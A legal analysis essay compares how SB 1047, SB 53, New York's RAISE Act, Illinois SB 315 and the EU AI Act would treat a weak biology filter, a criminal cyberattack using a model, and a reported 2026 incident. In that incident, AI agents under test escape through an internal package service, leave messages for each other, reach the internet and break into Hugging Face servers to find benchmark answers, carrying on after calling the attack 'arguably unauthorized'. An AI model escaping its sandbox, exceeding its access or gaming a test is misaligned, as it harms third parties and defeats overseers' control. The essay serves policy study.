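None of the three current state laws would prohibit a developer from knowingly releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, even with safeguards that often fail, as long as the developer described the danger honestly and kept its own promises. A regulator would have a stronger case under the EU's AI Act, SB 1047, or the first version of New York's RAISE Act, but would also have more to prove.

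Three cases show how the laws differ. The first two are invented.

1. *The weak filter.* A company's tests show that novices who use its new model complete most of the steps for making a known pathogen, while novices without it nearly always fail. The company's filter misses 30% of disguised requests for this help. A filter that misses only 3% would cost $5 million and delay the release by a month, which would cost $80 million in sales. The company releases the model with the weak filter. Nobody has misused it yet.
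2. *The directed attack.* A gang gets a model to write malicious code and explain how to use it against several electricity companies. The gang chooses the targets and approves each step. The attack destroys $2 billion of systems and data but injures nobody. The developer knew that its filter missed many hacking requests and had put off a cheap improvement.
3. *The Hugging Face attack.* In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

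The table assumes that every law was in force and covered the models and companies involved. SB 1047 never became law, and the New York and Illinois acts take effect in 2027.

| Law | Weak filter | Directed attack | Hugging Face attack | Who could act, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Violation: unreasonable risk | Violation: unreasonable risk | Probably had to report it | Attorney General: court order at any time; penalty after harm or an imminent threat |
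| SB 53 | Only if the company misled people or broke its framework | Probably only if the company broke its framework | Disputed duty to report | Attorney General: up to $1 million per violation, before or after harm |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Violation: unreasonable risk | Ban doesn't apply | Probably had to report it | Attorney General: court order and up to $10 million for a first violation, before or after harm |
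| RAISE Act, 2026 text | As in California, but the framework must be detailed | As in California | As in California, with a shorter deadline | Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, with a yearly audit | As in California, with a yearly audit | As in California, with a shorter deadline | Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Probable violation: too little mitigation | Probable violation: too little mitigation | Disputed, because of the research exemption | Commission: ordered safeguards, recall or a fine of up to 3% of turnover |

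### The weak filter

Suppose the company's framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, and its published summary gives the 30% figure. California's Attorney General would have no obvious violation to pursue under SB 53. The state could best argue that a filter can't be appropriate if the company knew of one that missed a tenth as many requests. A court might accept this, but the company would answer that it had promised to use its own judgment and had done so.

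If the summary instead claimed "robust protection against biological misuse", the case would be much easier to prove, because the Attorney General could compare the claim with the company's test results. Getting those results would probably take a subpoena or a whistleblower. Under SB 53, a company that overstates its safeguards is therefore easier to penalize than one that describes them honestly, even if both release the same model with the same filter.

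Under SB 1047 or New York's 2025 text, the state could challenge the release itself. The company's own records would show that the model helped novices, that the filter often failed and that a better one was affordable. Expert witnesses would still have to estimate how likely an attack was, but they could disagree widely without changing the result, because the better filter cost so little compared with the possible harm.

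If no better filter existed, the state would have had a stronger case under SB 1047, because New York's test for harm inflicted by an attacker was whether the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm.

SB 1047 might have allowed only a court order in this case, because nobody was known to be planning an attack. New York's 2025 text would have allowed a penalty as well.

The European Commission would have to show that the company did too little to mitigate a systemic risk. Turning down a $5 million filter to release earlier would be strong evidence of that. If the company had signed the Code of Practice, it would have had to explain to the AI Office why it considered the risk acceptable, so officials could learn about the filter without a subpoena.

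### The attack directed by criminals

In the second case, the attack causes twice the damage needed to meet California's $1 billion threshold, but it probably falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk in all three current state laws because people directed it. The developer wouldn't have to report it as a critical safety incident.

The ban on unreasonable risk in New York's 2025 text wouldn't have applied either, for nearly the same reason. That text would have let the state stop the release with the weak biology filter, which had hurt nobody, but not a release that led to $2 billion of damage. The developer might still have had to report its filter's failure if the attack gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, for example by showing that the model could have carried out the attack alone.

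California's strongest case would be that the developer broke a promise in its own framework. Suppose the developer promised stronger protection against hacking requests but never installed it. The developer could argue that SB 53 defines a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risk, so a promise about any other risk isn't legally part of it. The state has the better argument, because SB 53 penalises a failure to follow the framework and doesn't exempt any part of the document.

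SB 1047 covered precise instructions for such attacks. The Attorney General would have needed records of the gang's conversations with the model, proof that the model's help mattered, and evidence that an ordinary person couldn't easily have found the same information elsewhere. If the gang had attacked department stores instead of electricity companies, the Attorney General would have had to rely on the bill's vague catch-all for other grave harms.

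The EU's definition of systemic risk covers attacks that people direct. The attack alone wouldn't prove a violation, since good safeguards sometimes fail, but the developer's decision to put off a cheap improvement would help the Commission prove one. If all the electricity companies attacked were American, the Commission would also have to show that the model posed the same danger in Europe. That should be easy if the developer sold the model there with the same filter.

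### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well they can exploit software flaws. In its first account, dated 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The models' only link to the outside was an internal service called Artifactory, which fetched software packages for them.

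The trouble began two months before the attack, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May, an agent used Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviours in late May, but the leaders who responded to a later security problem didn't understand how significant the messages were.

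That problem came on 4 July, when the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks on the message board were among those 198. On 10 July an agent collected 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials. Over the next two days, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator access to several groups of machines. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the agents carried on.

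Most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks. They kept going because they believed the scoring program also checked how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's version didn't.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the attack to the police and other authorities without knowing whose model was responsible. It later found that the intruder had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Neither company reported any injuries or quantified the damage.

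OpenAI's two accounts give different impressions of how the company found out. In the first, OpenAI credits its security team with discovering the activity internally. In the later timeline, OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. These dates matter because a developer's reporting deadline usually depends on what it knew and when.

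### Which laws would have required a report

The dispute under SB 53 is about the act's item on deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the hardest part to prove is a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the financial damage was limited and the event was far from a mass disaster.

Their broader criticism is that SB 53's definition makes the duty to report depend on facts that a report should help the state investigate. A developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much the risk has grown, until someone has investigated.

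SB 1047 and New York's 2025 text would both have given a developer 72 hours to report that a model had acted without a user's request, or that important controls had failed, if this increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about the duty to report, but the bans on unreasonable risk wouldn't have applied to the testing itself, because both texts exempted evaluation.

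The 72 hours might even have started in May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet. If so, the state would have received a warning more than a month before the attack. But the Attorney General would have had to prove that the May events already showed an increased risk of mass harm, which is much harder to argue than for the July events.

Theft was one of the harms that allowed a penalty under SB 1047, and the agents took credentials and data. But the state would also have had to prove that a violation of the law caused the theft. A failure to report couldn't have caused it, because the report was due only after OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, and the theft happened the week before. So the state would have needed to show that an earlier violation, such as poor security, had let the agents out.

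In the EU, the dispute over the research exemption may partly depend on which model carried out each part of the attack. An unreleased research model led it, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also repeated one of the exploits and copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI describes only the research model as "pre-release", which suggests Sol was already on the market. If OpenAI was selling Sol in Europe, the exemption would be a weaker defence for Sol's part in the attack.

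The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about two weeks after the agents' last recorded activity, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for earlier conduct. The Commission could answer that the duty to mitigate had already applied for almost a year, or it could focus on what OpenAI did after 2 August.

### Why California turned to older laws

When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that interferes with rights shared by the whole community. Both let the state argue that OpenAI was careless, which SB 53 by itself doesn't prohibit.

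The state alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the attack, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This difference doesn't prove deception, because a company can leave incidents out without making a false statement. The state would have a stronger case if it could identify a public statement that the undisclosed incidents made misleading.

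OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. These are good reasons for a court to be lenient about the remedy, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions in July were adequate.

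The nuisance claim may be difficult because the known victims are a few companies and account holders. California would have to persuade the court that the testing endangered the wider public. If the state succeeds, the court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which SB 53 doesn't provide for.

States without frontier AI laws have also acted. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) joined a multistate letter arguing that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena in an investigation of OpenAI's oversight and safeguards.

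### Easy proof and useful proof

A missing document is the easiest violation to prove, because anyone can check whether a document is online. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. In such a case the company may still dispute that it had to publish the assessments, and publishing them doesn't make a model safer.

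Proving that a company broke a promise can reveal more about safety, because the promise may concern a real safeguard. But the result depends on how the company worded the promise, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A promise to block 95% of disguised requests, for example, would make the weak filter a clear violation in California.

An unreasonable-risk standard lets the state challenge the danger directly, but the trial is likely to be longer and more expensive. The weak filter is an easy case because the company rejected a cheap improvement. If the company had already installed every known safeguard, the court would have to resolve the experts' disagreement about the remaining risk or find that the state hadn't proved its case.

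A fixed level is clear only if both the regulator and the developer can measure it. A limit on failed test requests would work for the weak filter, because a laboratory could repeat the test in days.

Small losses of control are also countable, so a rule could limit how often agents reach the internet without permission, for example to once in 100,000 test runs. OpenAI's records from May might have shown a violation before the agents attacked anyone. However, the rule would measure small failures instead of the chance of a catastrophe. Companies might also look less carefully for failures that counted against them, so inspectors would need access to the logs.

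### Penalties compared with revenue

Suppose the company with the weak filter earns $5 billion a year and spent $300 million on computing power to train the model. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation equals less than two hours of the company's revenue. New York's 2025 text would have allowed a first penalty equal to about 18 hours of revenue. SB 1047's maximum of $30 million equals about two days of revenue, and the EU's maximum fine of $150 million equals 11 days.

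The company saved $85 million by releasing the model early with the weak filter. Of these penalties, only the EU's maximum fine is larger. Even facing that fine, a company that cared only about money would install the better filter only if it thought the chance of receiving the full amount was above about 57% (85 ÷ 150). A court order to withdraw the model could be a stronger deterrent than a fine, because the company would lose the sales it hoped to gain by releasing early.

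California's older law may also be more expensive for OpenAI than SB 53. Its maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but courts can count many violations. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about encyclopedia salesmen, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who received the false claims. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 10,000 people, the maximum would be $25 million for each of the two defendants.

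### Constitutional challenges

A company facing an unreasonable-risk law in the United States would probably argue that the law is too vague. The Constitution requires a law to give fair notice of what it prohibits. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down a criminal ban on "unjust or unreasonable" prices because sellers couldn't tell which prices were illegal. But in *Nash v. United States* (1913), it rejected a vagueness challenge to a criminal antitrust law that prohibited "undue" restraints on trade, reasoning that the law often requires people to judge matters of degree and may punish them if they judge wrongly.

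A law like SB 1047 would probably survive a vagueness challenge, because courts are more tolerant of vague wording in business rules with civil penalties, and reasonable care is a familiar standard. Courts would have especially little sympathy for the company with the weak filter, since it knew about both the danger and a cheap remedy. A company that had taken every known precaution would have a better argument. SB 53's duty to follow one's own framework is even less vulnerable to such a challenge, because a company can hardly claim it had no notice of promises it wrote itself.

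SB 53 is more open to challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient when a law requires a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells. They are stricter when a law requires a business to express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

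Test results and descriptions of filters look like facts about a product, so California could probably require companies to disclose them. A company's views on which risks are catastrophic are closer to opinion, especially on loss of control, where experts disagree. California's best reply is that SB 53 concerns the physical dangers of a product, whereas the social media law concerned companies' views on other people's speech. That distinction is fairly persuasive, but disclosure laws are still more open to legal challenge than their modest demands might suggest.

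xAI has already challenged a different California law, which requires AI companies to reveal what data they trained on. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of that law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The same argument would be weaker against SB 53, because developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

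### Can injured people use these laws?

The civil penalties in the state laws go to the government, so someone injured partly because of a model needs a separate claim, usually for negligence or a defective product. People already bring such claims without relying on frontier AI laws. For example, the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over a ChatGPT user's mental health crisis, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week.

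Breaking a safety statute can make negligence easier to prove. A California court presumes that a defendant was careless if all of these conditions hold:

1. The defendant broke a statute or regulation.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The law was meant to prevent that kind of injury.
4. The victim belongs to the group the law was meant to protect.

The rule varies by state. In Illinois, for example, breaking a safety statute counts as evidence of negligence, but the defendant can still show that it acted reasonably.

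Suppose terrorists later use the model with the weak filter to infect 80 people. If the company had promised the better filter in its framework but left it out, the victims could argue that the violation allowed the attack. If the company had only published its risk assessment three weeks late, they would have much more trouble making that argument, because the delay probably didn't cause the infections. A duty to install safeguards therefore helps victims much more than a duty to publish documents, although the documents may still show what the company knew.

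The electricity companies in the second case would probably get no such help from SB 53, even if the developer had broken its framework, because a cyberattack directed by people seems to fall outside the harms the act was meant to prevent. The companies could still sue for ordinary negligence over their damaged systems. Shops that lost sales in a blackout would have a weaker claim, because the California Supreme Court held in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that businesses near the leak couldn't recover purely financial losses in negligence.

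European victims may soon find it easier to claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the victim's injury, unless the company proves otherwise. It isn't settled whether the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk counts as such a requirement. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it could help a person infected in a biological attack but not an electricity company.
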